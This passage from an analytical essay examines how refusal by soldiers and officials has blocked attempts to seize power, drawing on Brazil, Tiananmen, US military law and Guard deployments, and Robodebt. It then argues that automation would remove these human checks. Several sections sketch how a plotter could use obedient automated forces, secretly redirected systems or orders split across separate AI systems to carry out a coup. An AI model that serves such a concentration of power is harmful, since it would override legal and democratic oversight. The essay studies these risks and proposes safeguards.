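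In Brazil, refusal came even earlier, before any order reached the barracks. Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election and, before leaving office, discussed with the heads of the armed forces a decree that could have overturned the result. According to testimony in the criminal case, the commanders of the army and the air force declined to take part, while the navy's commander offered his support. The plan needed the army, so it stalled. In 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison. Powell and Thyne's data leave out cases like this one.

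In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal did not stop the army from attacking protesters. That May, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him and later imprisoned him. The 38th went in under other officers, along with units from elsewhere in the country, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more, on the night of 3 June and the following morning.

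Refusal by two commanders was enough in Brazil because nobody else could get the army to take part. In Beijing, the leadership overcame one commander's refusal because it had other officers and units, and about two weeks to use them. Four famous cases can't show how often refusal works, but they suggest that success depends on how easily a leader can bypass the people who refuse.

### How much force needs no willing soldier

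Automation would let leaders bypass soldiers who refuse orders. If a Brazilian president could have commanded machines directly, the army commander's refusal might not have stopped him. With machines on the streets of Leipzig, Berlin would not have needed Hackenberg unless someone had reserved a decision for him. Machines would also lack the motive that Paine describes, because they have no careers to protect under the next government.

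Automation would remove McMahon and Slantchev's dilemma too, but only for a ruler who controlled the machines. She could make her guard as strong as she liked without the risk that it would seize power for itself. If an officer held the access codes, or a company executive could secretly redirect the systems, that person would take the general's place in the model. The cost c might then be lower than the general's, because the officer or executive would have no soldiers to persuade.

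A few loyal units have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the measure to watch is the share of usable force that needs no willing soldiers. A drone count doesn't measure this share, because fifty drones that obey one commander add to it and ten thousand that each need a pilot do not. The share should also be compared with the forces that would actually fight. If three of an army's 100 brigades are automated and obey the plotter, two fight for the government and 95 stay in barracks, the plotter controls only 3 per cent of the army but three of the five brigades fighting. Forethought adds that a hacker could disable some automated systems and take over others, which would shrink the opposition as well as enlarge the plotter's force.

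A small automated force could also change what human officers do. Suppose the first of ten brigade commanders will join a coup if he sees one brigade committed, the second if he sees two, and so on up to ten. None of them joins, because none is willing to go first. If the plotter has one automated brigade that obeys him, the first commander joins, then the second, and eventually all ten. But if the most willing commander needs to see three brigades committed, one automated brigade changes nothing. Strong civil-military norms could therefore still protect a partly automated army, and they might even matter most at that stage.

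By late 2026 no army had replaced its soldiers with forces of this kind. Drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, but a person usually flew each one or chose its target, even when software guided the last part of the flight. Forethought described the military AI of 2025 as designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping its use lawful. A US directive first issued in 2012 calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

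### The people automated forces still need

An army with few soldiers may still have many people who can refuse orders. Someone has to charge batteries, load weapons, repair engines, run the communications network and update the software. Drones have needed large ground crews. In 2011, US Air Force officials said it took about 170 people to keep one Predator flying around the clock. Smaller drones need far fewer people each, but they break or get lost more often, so an army that relies on them depends on a steady supply from factories.

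This is a good argument against expecting an early coup carried out by machines alone. The protection these people offer depends partly on how quickly their refusal would take effect. A commander who must approve an attack can stop it at once, and network staff might stop it within minutes. Mechanics might need days, and a manufacturer that stopped sending spare parts might need months. The Algiers putsch was over in less than a week, so a coup using machines that were already armed and charged might succeed before most of the people who maintain them could affect the outcome. Suppliers would matter more to whether the new rulers could stay in power.

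Technicians are also fewer than soldiers, so a leader can more easily choose them for their loyalty. But specialists are harder to replace than General Xu was, and one of them could quietly disable a system without defying anyone in public. Their influence may shrink as robots improve. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. However, robots would need major technical advances before they could do every job in a repair depot.

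Of all these people, the commander who approves each attack can block one fastest, but his veto may also be the easiest to remove. His approval is needed only because a rule or a software setting requires it, and a leader with enough authority could change either. A mechanic, by contrast, is physically necessary until a machine can do the same work.

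## What American law and custom allow soldiers to refuse

American soldiers may refuse an illegal order, and they must refuse one that plainly requires a crime. But the law puts most of the risk of misjudging an order's legality on the soldier who refuses it. The orders most useful for concentrating power might also look ordinary to the people carrying them out.

### From the order to the court martial

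Suppose a captain serves in the National Guard, the part-time force that states share with the federal government, and the president has called her into federal service. She receives an order to keep everyone out of a public building and suspects the order has a political purpose.

Military law starts from a soldier's duty to obey. Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, wilfully disobeying a superior officer carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison, or death in wartime. Article 92 covers other failures to obey. A conviction can also bring a dishonourable discharge and a federal criminal record, according to *What to Know About Obeying an Unlawful Military Order*, a guide from the law firm UCMJ Defense.

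These articles cover orders from officers better than orders from politicians. The Defense Department's Manual for Courts-Martial limits one part of Article 92 to orders from members of the armed forces, and the president is a civilian. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, military courts have only limited ways to punish a senior officer who directly disobeys the president. These limits don't help the captain, because her order comes from a colonel.

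A soldier who refuses an order also faces the presumption that orders are lawful. MyMilitaryBenefits' *Refusing an Illegal Military Order* quotes the Manual for Courts-Martial, which warns that an order to perform a military duty is disobeyed "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

American soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which is one so plainly illegal that any ordinary soldier would recognise it as unlawful. The best-known American case is Lieutenant William Calley's, whose soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. Calley said he had been following orders, but the highest military court upheld his murder conviction in 1973.

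The duty to refuse is weaker than that case suggests. Another Lawfare article points out that military law neither defines an unlawful order nor makes it a crime in itself to obey one. Calley went to prison for murder, and keeping people out of a building is not a comparable crime. The captain would probably face no charge for obeying, even if a court later found the deployment illegal.

A soldier who thought only about punishment would therefore need to be very sure an order was illegal before refusing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a legal order and obeying an illegal one carry the same sentence, but that courts punish every soldier who does the first and only one in ten who do the second, because the illegality is rarely obvious. If q is the chance that the order is illegal, her expected punishment is (1 − q) sentences if she refuses and 0.1 × q if she obeys, so she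 does better to refuse only if q is above about 91 per cent.

A service member who doubts that an order is lawful can ask for advice. The Orders Project connects service members with experienced lawyers. Its *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* recommends getting the order in writing and consulting the chain of command, a military lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain. But it warns service members not to delay compliance while they seek clarification, and not to say they refuse unless the order is clearly illegal.

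Most legal checking should happen before an order reaches the captain. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* describes a "compact" in which soldiers obey and the chain of command, including its civilian leaders, commits to a meaningful process for ensuring that orders are lawful. Uniformed lawyers called judge advocates advise commanders. If their advice is bad, or if commanders ignore it, she has little chance of learning this from the order itself.

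If a soldier refuses an order and the army prosecutes her, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. *United States v. New* settled this point. Michael New, an army medic, refused in October 1995 to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia. His commander gave him a second chance, but he refused again. His unit left without him eleven days later, and his refusal had no effect on the mission. A court-martial convicted him, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001.

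### What troops may do at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law, for instance by making arrests, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. It doesn't cover National Guard members under a governor's command. Violating the act is a crime, but almost no one has been prosecuted for it.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes with roots in the 1790s. A president may use troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. A president may also use them when violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state fails to protect them. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, against the governor's wishes, so that Black pupils could attend a white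 school. The Act leaves its key terms undefined, and in 1827 the Supreme Court treated a president's judgement that an emergency existed as final. Invoking the Act would make many otherwise illegal orders lawful, or at least very hard to call manifestly unlawful.

A third law, usually known as Section 12406, allows a president to take control of a state's National Guard. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) lists its three conditions: an invasion or the danger of one, a rebellion or the danger of one, or the president's inability to execute the laws "with the regular forces". Most of the recent litigation has depended on how courts interpret those last four words.

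### The city deployments of 2020 and 2025

On 1 June 2020, during protests over the murder of George Floyd, President Trump threatened to send the army into American cities. His defence secretary, Mark Esper, wrote in his memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), that Trump had asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. Esper and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued against invoking the Insurrection Act, and Esper said so publicly on 3 June. Active-duty units waited at bases near Washington, but Trump did not invoke the Act. He dismissed Esper that November. Trump's advisers stopped the plan before any soldier had to refuse an order, but he could have overruled them.

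In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump took control of 4,000 California Guard members. Within days, Judge Charles Breyer ruled this illegal. A week later, the Ninth Circuit allowed the deployment to continue while the government appealed (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025). In October, the court also deferred to Trump's assessment of Portland, Oregon, holding that it fell within "a range of honest judgment" (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

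The Supreme Court changed the law in December 2025 with *Trump v. Illinois*. Trump had called up 300 Illinois Guard members to protect federal staff and property around Chicago, and his lawyers said "regular forces" in Section 12406 meant civilian officers such as immigration agents. The Court concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard under this condition only where the military could lawfully execute the laws but is unable to, and the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to execute them. The government argued that guarding federal property did not count as executing the laws under that Act. The Court answered that if so, it was hard to see how it could count as executing the laws under Section 12406.

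Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* reports that the vote was 6–3. Justice Alito objected in dissent that Illinois had accepted the government's reading of "regular forces" in the lower courts. The decision was preliminary and did not address the Insurrection Act. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that it also did not address the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. He thought presidents might now use regular troops more and the Guard less.

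| City | Law the president relied on | What the courts did | Troops in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Section 12406 | An appeals court allowed the deployment in June 2025 and ruled it illegal in October 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Portland | Section 12406 | A trial judge blocked it, and the appeal waited for the Supreme Court | Withdrawn |
| Chicago | Section 12406 | The Supreme Court refused to allow it | Withdrawn |
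| Washington | D.C. Militia Code | A trial judge ruled it illegal, but an appeals court let it continue | Nearly 3,100 |

The Los Angeles ruling came on 23 October 2026, after the troops had left. The two judges in the majority, Jennifer Sung and Eric Miller, had sat on the panel that let the deployment continue in 2025. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), they held that sporadic violence at protests was not a rebellion. They also refused to let the government drop its appeal, because it could then have avoided a binding precedent and raised the same arguments again. Somin expects little immediate effect but welcomes the finding that courts can review such decisions and owe the president only limited deference.

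A federal court ruled that the order sending Guard members to Los Angeles in June 2025 was illegal. A week later an appeals court called the order probably lawful, and 16 months after that the same appeals court called it illegal. Nobody could fairly expect an ordinary soldier to have recognised that it was illegal. The courts did constrain the president, who withdrew the Guard from three cities after losing in the Supreme Court, but a seizure of power could be over long before such a case ended.

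Washington has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president. In November 2025, Judge Jia Cobb ruled against the Guard's deployment in the city, but the appeals court suspended her ruling, and the Pentagon has extended the mission to 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends (Frudd, 2026, *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars*). The appeals court heard arguments on 14 October 2026 and had not ruled by early November. Two memos that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in October 2026 allow rifles on some operations and let the US Marshals use a Guard brigade to help defend "key federal facilities" (Associated Press, *Hegseth allows National Guard to boost DC patrols with military vehicles*).

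### A lawful order with an unlawful purpose

Guarding federal buildings is ordinary work, and nothing in the memos suggests any other aim. But an order can be lawful on its face and still serve an unlawful end. Each January after a presidential election, Congress meets in the Capitol to count the electoral votes. An order to let nobody into the building might protect Congress from a riot or prevent the count, and the soldier at the door could not tell which from the order's wording.

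A plotter can also divide the work among several units. One unit closes roads for public safety, another secures a telephone exchange, and a third takes senators to a base for their own protection. Each commander has an order with a plausible reason, and only someone who sees all three orders would recognise a coup.

Military law offers limited help to soldiers who want to refuse an order. The UCMJ Defense guide cites a 1955 case for the rule that an order is unlawful if its sole object is a private end. An order that benefits the command as well as an individual is lawful, so a president could usually keep a self-serving order lawful by giving it some public purpose.

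Soldiers who know an order's real purpose are in a stronger position to refuse it. According to the Orders Project, a soldier who actually knows that an order is illegal has a duty to disobey it, even if the illegality is not obvious. Soldiers would usually have to learn of the illegality from someone outside the chain of command, perhaps a reporter, a judge or a member of Congress.

### The dismissals and the lawmakers' video

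In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the navy, and announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In August Hegseth dismissed General Jeffrey Kruse, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. The president may remove officers from such posts without proving misconduct. The Senate confirmed Brown's successor, Dan Caine, in April 2025.

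The dismissals do not show that the new officers would carry out illegal orders. The new officers swore the same oath, and most judge advocates kept their jobs. But a lawyer who has seen her chief dismissed has a reason to soften her advice, and replacing a few people at the top can weaken a process that everyone below relies on.

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, told service members in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not name a particular order. Trump accused them of "seditious behavior, punishable by death", according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede*. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, but a grand jury refused to indict.

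Hegseth also tried to punish Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, with a letter of censure and a possible cut in his retirement rank and pay. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Leon blocked this on 12 February 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. When the appeals court heard the case in May, two of the three judges voiced scepticism about the government's position. The government's lawyer accepted that an instructor at a military academy could properly teach the rule Kelly had stated, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reports that in mid-September the appeal was still pending and the order protecting Kelly remained in force.

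Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, then included the treatment of Kelly and the war in Iran in eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. The House blocked them on 10 November by 211 votes to 204 (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*). Eleven Democrats missed the vote, enough to have changed the result (The UnPopulist, *There Is No Good Reason Not to Impeach Trump’s Rogue Cabinet Members*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could try again.

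Kelly's success so far protects a retired officer who speaks in public, but not a serving captain who gives her company the same advice. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of an active-duty army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. The video may still matter to serving soldiers, since each knows that many others have heard it. De Gaulle's 1961 broadcast had the same advantage, but he forbade soldiers to obey particular generals, whereas the lawmakers left soldiers to decide which orders were illegal.

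### What soldiers say they would do

Surveys suggest that American soldiers know the rule. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops. About four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey illegal orders, and only 9 per cent chose the answer "obey any order". When the researchers asked for examples of obviously unlawful orders, about a quarter of the sample named harming civilians, the most common reply.

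Opinion was more divided in a much older survey that described a particular order. In 1994 Ernest Guy Cunningham, a naval officer writing a master's thesis, surveyed 300 marines at a base in California. He described a government ban on most firearms and asked whether they agreed with the statement "I would fire upon U.S. citizens who refuse or resist confiscation". About 62 per cent disagreed, 26 per cent agreed and 12 per cent had no opinion. The survey covered one base three decades ago, so it is weak evidence about today's forces. But the difference between the two surveys suggests that a general question about illegal orders probably overstates how many soldiers would refuse a specific one with an official justification.

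People are also bad at predicting whether they would disobey. In a 2012 experiment, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked students to help recruit others for a clearly unethical study, and 77 per cent complied. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group, fewer than 4 per cent said they would comply.

These students risked nothing by refusing, while a soldier risks prison. But soldiers are trained in the law of war, and they act in groups. In one of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks until they reached the maximum. When two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 people went to the maximum. Stated intentions are therefore better evidence of what soldiers consider right than of how many would refuse. That number would depend heavily on whether someone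 else refused first.

### Who decides that the constitution is under attack?

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. He says officers should give their advice and then carry out a lawful policy even if they expect it to fail, because voters chose the politicians and can remove them. Under this principle, an officer's own view of the national interest cannot justify refusing a lawful order, though the principle doesn't oblige anyone to obey an illegal one.

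Others argue that officers owe their loyalty to the constitution and must resist a president who attacks it. John Nagl and Paul Yingling, two retired army officers, took this argument furthest in an open letter to Milley in August 2020. They wrote that if Trump lost the election and refused to leave office, Milley must order the military to remove him by force.

Both sides agree that soldiers should refuse an order to massacre civilians. They disagree about who should act when a leader uses apparently lawful orders to attack the constitution. Feaver's position leaves that mainly to courts, Congress and voters. Critics can reply that these institutions may act too late, and the Los Angeles litigation gives that argument some support. But asking generals to remove a president would give the generals a power that voters could not take away in an election.

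Mistaken refusals are also likely if real attempts to seize power are rare. In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 doubtful orders is part of such an attempt, and officers correctly refuse those orders 90 per cent of the time and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the others. They would refuse about 51 of every 1,000 doubtful orders, and on average fewer than one of those refusals would be justified. About 50 mistaken refusals might still be acceptable if a justified one prevented a dictatorship, unless officers came to see refusal as a normal way to influence policy.

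A habit of refusal can threaten civilian rule. Generals who learned that they could block an illegal deployment might later block a lawful budget cut or peace agreement. In 1960 and 1980, Turkish officers overthrew elected governments and claimed to be protecting the republic. A narrow rule would reduce this danger. Officers could, for instance, agree never to use force to stop an election, a vote count or a sitting legislature. This would also help each officer predict what the others would do, though it would not stop officers from following an order whose purpose was hidden from them.

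### If the order goes to an autonomous system

If the order to close the public building went to an autonomous system instead of the captain, the duty to obey would be built into the system's design, and no threat of prison would be needed to enforce it. The presumption of lawfulness would become a default setting under which the system carried out any order from an authorised user.

A military AI system would apply the manifestly unlawful standard only if someone built it in. Military law contains no definition for designers to copy, and a test based on what an ordinary soldier would recognise is hard to apply to software. A well-designed system might still do better than the captain if it received the orders for the roads, the telephone exchange and the senators together, because it might recognise a plan that no single human commander could see. A plotter could prevent this by giving each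 order to a separate system, or by removing the standard.

Military lawyers would do more of their work in advance, by reviewing the software and the rules for its use. One lawyer's approval might then cover thousands of machines, and there would be no soldiers in the field to seek a second opinion. Dismissing a lawyer could therefore matter more than it does now.

A court martial could not deter an AI system, but it could still deter the officers who gave the system orders or changed its rules. The president could pardon those officers, though, and he has considerable immunity for official acts. Judges could still declare the deployment illegal, as they did with the one in Los Angeles, but the ruling would have no effect on the ground unless whoever controlled the system switched it off.

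## Civil servants as a check on leaders, and their replacement by AI

Officials can obstruct a leader more quietly than soldiers can, and usually at less risk. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of about 200 supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later handed it to a congressional committee.

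### How officials resist

Delay like this works best when the leader can't complain about it openly. Officials can also ask for an order in writing, which makes a superior take responsibility and leaves evidence. In Britain, if the top official in a ministry thinks a spending decision is improper or wasteful, they can insist on a written direction from the minister. The policy still goes ahead, but the auditors see a copy of the direction.

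An official's refusal to sign matters when a decision needs a signature. In February 2025 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, who was running the office, resigned instead, and several colleagues also left. The department found another lawyer to sign the request. But the refusals had become public, and the judge closed the case permanently, so the government could not threaten Adams with reviving it.

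An official who resigns in protest can be replaced by someone willing to carry out the order, so resignation works mostly by alarming other people. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months. Officials who stay can leak to reporters, at some risk of prosecution, or go to an inspector general, a watchdog inside an agency who can demand documents and who reports to Congress.

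*Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (Brehm and Gates 1997) suggests that such resistance is uncommon. Surveys of federal employees and data on how police officers and social workers spent their time showed that most worked hard and few deliberately undermined a policy. Their conduct depended more on their own views and their colleagues' than on supervision. A leader would therefore struggle to make hostile officials cooperate by watching them more closely, but could get much the same cooperation by choosing officials who agree with him.

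*Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration* (Bauer et al., 2021) collects case studies of governments that tried to reshape their civil services. These governments centralise decisions, move money away from units they distrust, replace staff, demand loyalty and reduce outside scrutiny. Overall, the cases include more examples of governments succeeding than of officials stopping them. Hungary's new government passed a law in 2010 that let it dismiss officials without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in early 2011 but left it in force for several more months.

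Nobody seems to have compiled a list of cases of bureaucratic resistance like Powell and Thyne's list of coups, so we don't know how often such resistance succeeds. Any such list would be badly biased, because quiet delay that works often leaves no trace. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report is a rare inside account of one administration. Mueller examined about ten episodes in which President Trump may have tried to obstruct the investigation into Russian interference. He concluded that Trump's efforts to influence the investigation mostly failed, largely because people around Trump declined to carry out his orders. Most of them were political appointees and aides whom Trump could have dismissed at any time, so legal job protection does not explain their refusals. Trump could choose different people in his second term.

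### What has changed in Washington since January 2025

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed inspectors general at about 17 agencies in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a substantive reason for each dismissal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law. But she refused to reinstate the eight who sued, because he could have given notice and lawfully removed them a month later. She postponed their other claims until the Supreme Court decided a case about the president's removal power. The Court ruled in Trump's favour in June 2026, and the lawsuit was still open in July.

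*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the average inspector general's office in Cabinet departments has shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024 and publishes fewer reports. The Justice Department's separate office for misconduct by its lawyers has shrunk from 29 employees to 16. Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* found that this office received 1,666 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, the most since 2005, and opened seven investigations, the fewest in two decades. A department spokesperson told Reuters that it still investigates allegations rigorously.

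The second change is a new job category called Schedule Policy/Career, for permanent staff who influence policy. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 employees into it, far fewer than the 50,000 his administration had first estimated. They can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases from dismissed federal workers. Their own agency, rather than an independent office, now investigates their whistleblower complaints, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, points out that retaliation against whistleblowers is still forbidden, but an agency that wants to retaliate is unlikely to investigate itself fairly.

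*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) examines the order's 229-page list of positions. Most are managerial, and many concern purchasing, personnel and budgets more than policy. The White House budget office, which has 518 employees, moved 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000, moved 81. The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* notes that the list also includes lawyers who determine whether an agency's actions are legal. Writing that an order is illegal takes more courage when a lawyer can lose her job without a hearing. Bednar suspects that the administration began with a short list because it would be easier to defend in court. Several unions and advocacy groups have sued, and the cases still appear to be undecided.

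The administration has also dismissed career staff outside this category, claiming that the Constitution lets it ignore their legal protections. In July 2025 it sent a dismissal email to Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump dislikes. On 26 October 2026, Furman (2026) ruled in *Opinion and Order* that her dismissal was unlawful. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that she received back pay only up to December 2025, when she took another job. The Justice Department says it will appeal. According to International Business Times UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*, the ruling did not decide whether the motive was political retaliation.

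The Merit Systems Protection Board had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in March 2026, deciding that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that a full appeals court agreed to review that decision. In *Quick Take*, Ricketts (2026) expected the hearing before the end of December. This case could affect far more officials than Comey's. The board's own members can also lose their jobs. Trump removed one in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her challenge, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

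Most of the staff cuts were departures that employees had at least formally agreed to, which makes them hard to challenge. OPM's director said that about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce. FedScoop's *IRS systems were accessible to thousands of staffers on leave, watchdog finds* reports that nearly 21,500 IRS employees signed up for deferred resignation. In July 2025, the Supreme Court allowed agencies to continue planning mass layoffs while lawsuits went on. Unions had more success against the layoffs announced during that autumn's government shutdown. A judge blocked them, staff who had lost their jobs returned, and the administration agreed in September 2026 to withdraw the policy, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*.

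That month a judge also stopped the government from asking job applicants how they would advance the president's priorities, a question that had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. He did not stop agencies from using the answers they already had, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

### Where agencies already use AI

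While these changes affect who does the government's work, AI is changing how much of that work needs a person. A federal inventory for 2024, which excluded the military and intelligence agencies, listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as the year before. Many are routine, such as sorting email, but others help officials decide whom to investigate, pay or detain.

| Area | What the software does | What a person still has to do |
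|---|---|---|
| Tax enforcement | Helps choose returns to audit | A supervisor approves many penalties in writing, but not those that computers calculate automatically |
| Disability benefits | Flags claims likely to succeed and searches medical records | An examiner makes the first decision, and a judge can hear an appeal |
| Immigration enforcement | Scores how likely people are to abscond and matches faces | An officer signs the arrest warrant, and an immigration judge or officer orders removal |
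| Monitoring of visa holders | Searches social media posts | An official revokes the visa |

Prosecutors must still sign criminal charges, and judges must still sign search warrants. White House rules from April 2025 also require human oversight of "high-impact" AI, but they exclude national security systems and allow waivers.

A named official is a weak check if she has no time to consider each case. Someone who approves 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and may know nothing about a case except the software's recommendation. Congress has already gone further with the tax rule in the table, which exempts some penalties from human approval because a computer calculated them.

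### Robodebt

Australia went much further with its benefit system, using software far simpler than modern AI. In a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government began in 2015 to compare the earnings that welfare recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year. After the government automated the process in 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

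Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the software often divided the total by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she had been overpaid. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before. If she didn't, the government would treat the supposed overpayment as a debt and could take it from her benefits or tax refund.

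Officials did object. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that reached the Cabinet did not mention the problem. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the cases, warned her superiors in 2017 that the debts were wrong. Her warnings changed nothing, and she left. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The government continued the scheme without appealing, so no court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so few other people could use his reasoning. The government did not renew Carney's appointment that September.

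Legal aid lawyers brought cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the first client's debt before the court could rule. In November 2019, facing a second case, it stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that the second client's debt was invalid. That was almost five years after the first legal advice and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

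Robodebt is good evidence that a strong democracy can run an unlawful automated system for years, and that a government can avoid a court ruling by giving in to each person who sues. It is poor evidence about advanced AI, because the error was crude arithmetic that a capable AI system might have caught, and nobody was trying to seize power. The lawyers, the caseworker and the tribunal member all objected, but managers and ministers carried on. Anyone who relies on human officials as a safeguard has to explain why those officials would do better against a leader who was breaking the law deliberately.

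### Fewer people to refuse

A large number of officials can be a useful check even if each one usually fails to act. Suppose each person who handles an unlawful order has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 500 people involved, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. With five, it is about 5 per cent. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because colleagues influence one another and a whole office can go along with something, as the staff behind Robodebt did. But exposure is still more likely when more people are involved, and automation reduces the number involved.

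Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) also warns that AI would replace officials who might refuse or slow down unlawful orders, and would remove the ordinary friction of a large bureaucracy, which hampers good and bad policies alike. Cheap data processing could let a government prosecute far more political enemies than investigators could once have handled. AI companies are badly placed to notice such abuses because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

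Forethought's remedies include training government AI to follow the law rather than just its instructions. It leaves open which laws should count and how a system would judge whether an action is likely to break them. It also wants agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. It argues that whistleblowers in national security agencies should be able to speak to Congress, and that Congress's auditors should have the capacity to inspect those agencies' AI. It would attach such rules to the yearly defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. Forethought accepts that some of the rules may slow AI adoption and leave democracies weaker against foreign rivals.

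I find the proposals for Congress and the courts more convincing than any that rely on watchdogs inside the executive. A log is useful only if someone independent reads it. The inspectors general who might do so now work in smaller offices for a president who has shown he can dismiss them, while Congress's auditors answer to a different branch.

### The case against resistance

Outsiders can't easily tell an official who is slowing an unlawful order from one who is slowing a lawful order they dislike. The order that moved the 8,000 employees, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, calls the power to remove them "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Americans for Prosperity's *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published* (2026) warns that staff whom no one can manage may act as a "Fourth Branch" of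 government. This argument, which is much like Feaver's about military officers, is serious because voters can't remove an official who quietly blocks a good policy. If officials delayed every programme they opposed, elections would have much less effect on policy than voters think.

But Congress is elected too, and it passed the laws that protect civil servants. An official who follows a statute against a president's wishes is obeying one set of elected politicians over another. The difficulty is greatest when the law is vague and the official has strong opinions. A protected right to demand a written order would help in those cases, because it would expose the decision without blocking it.

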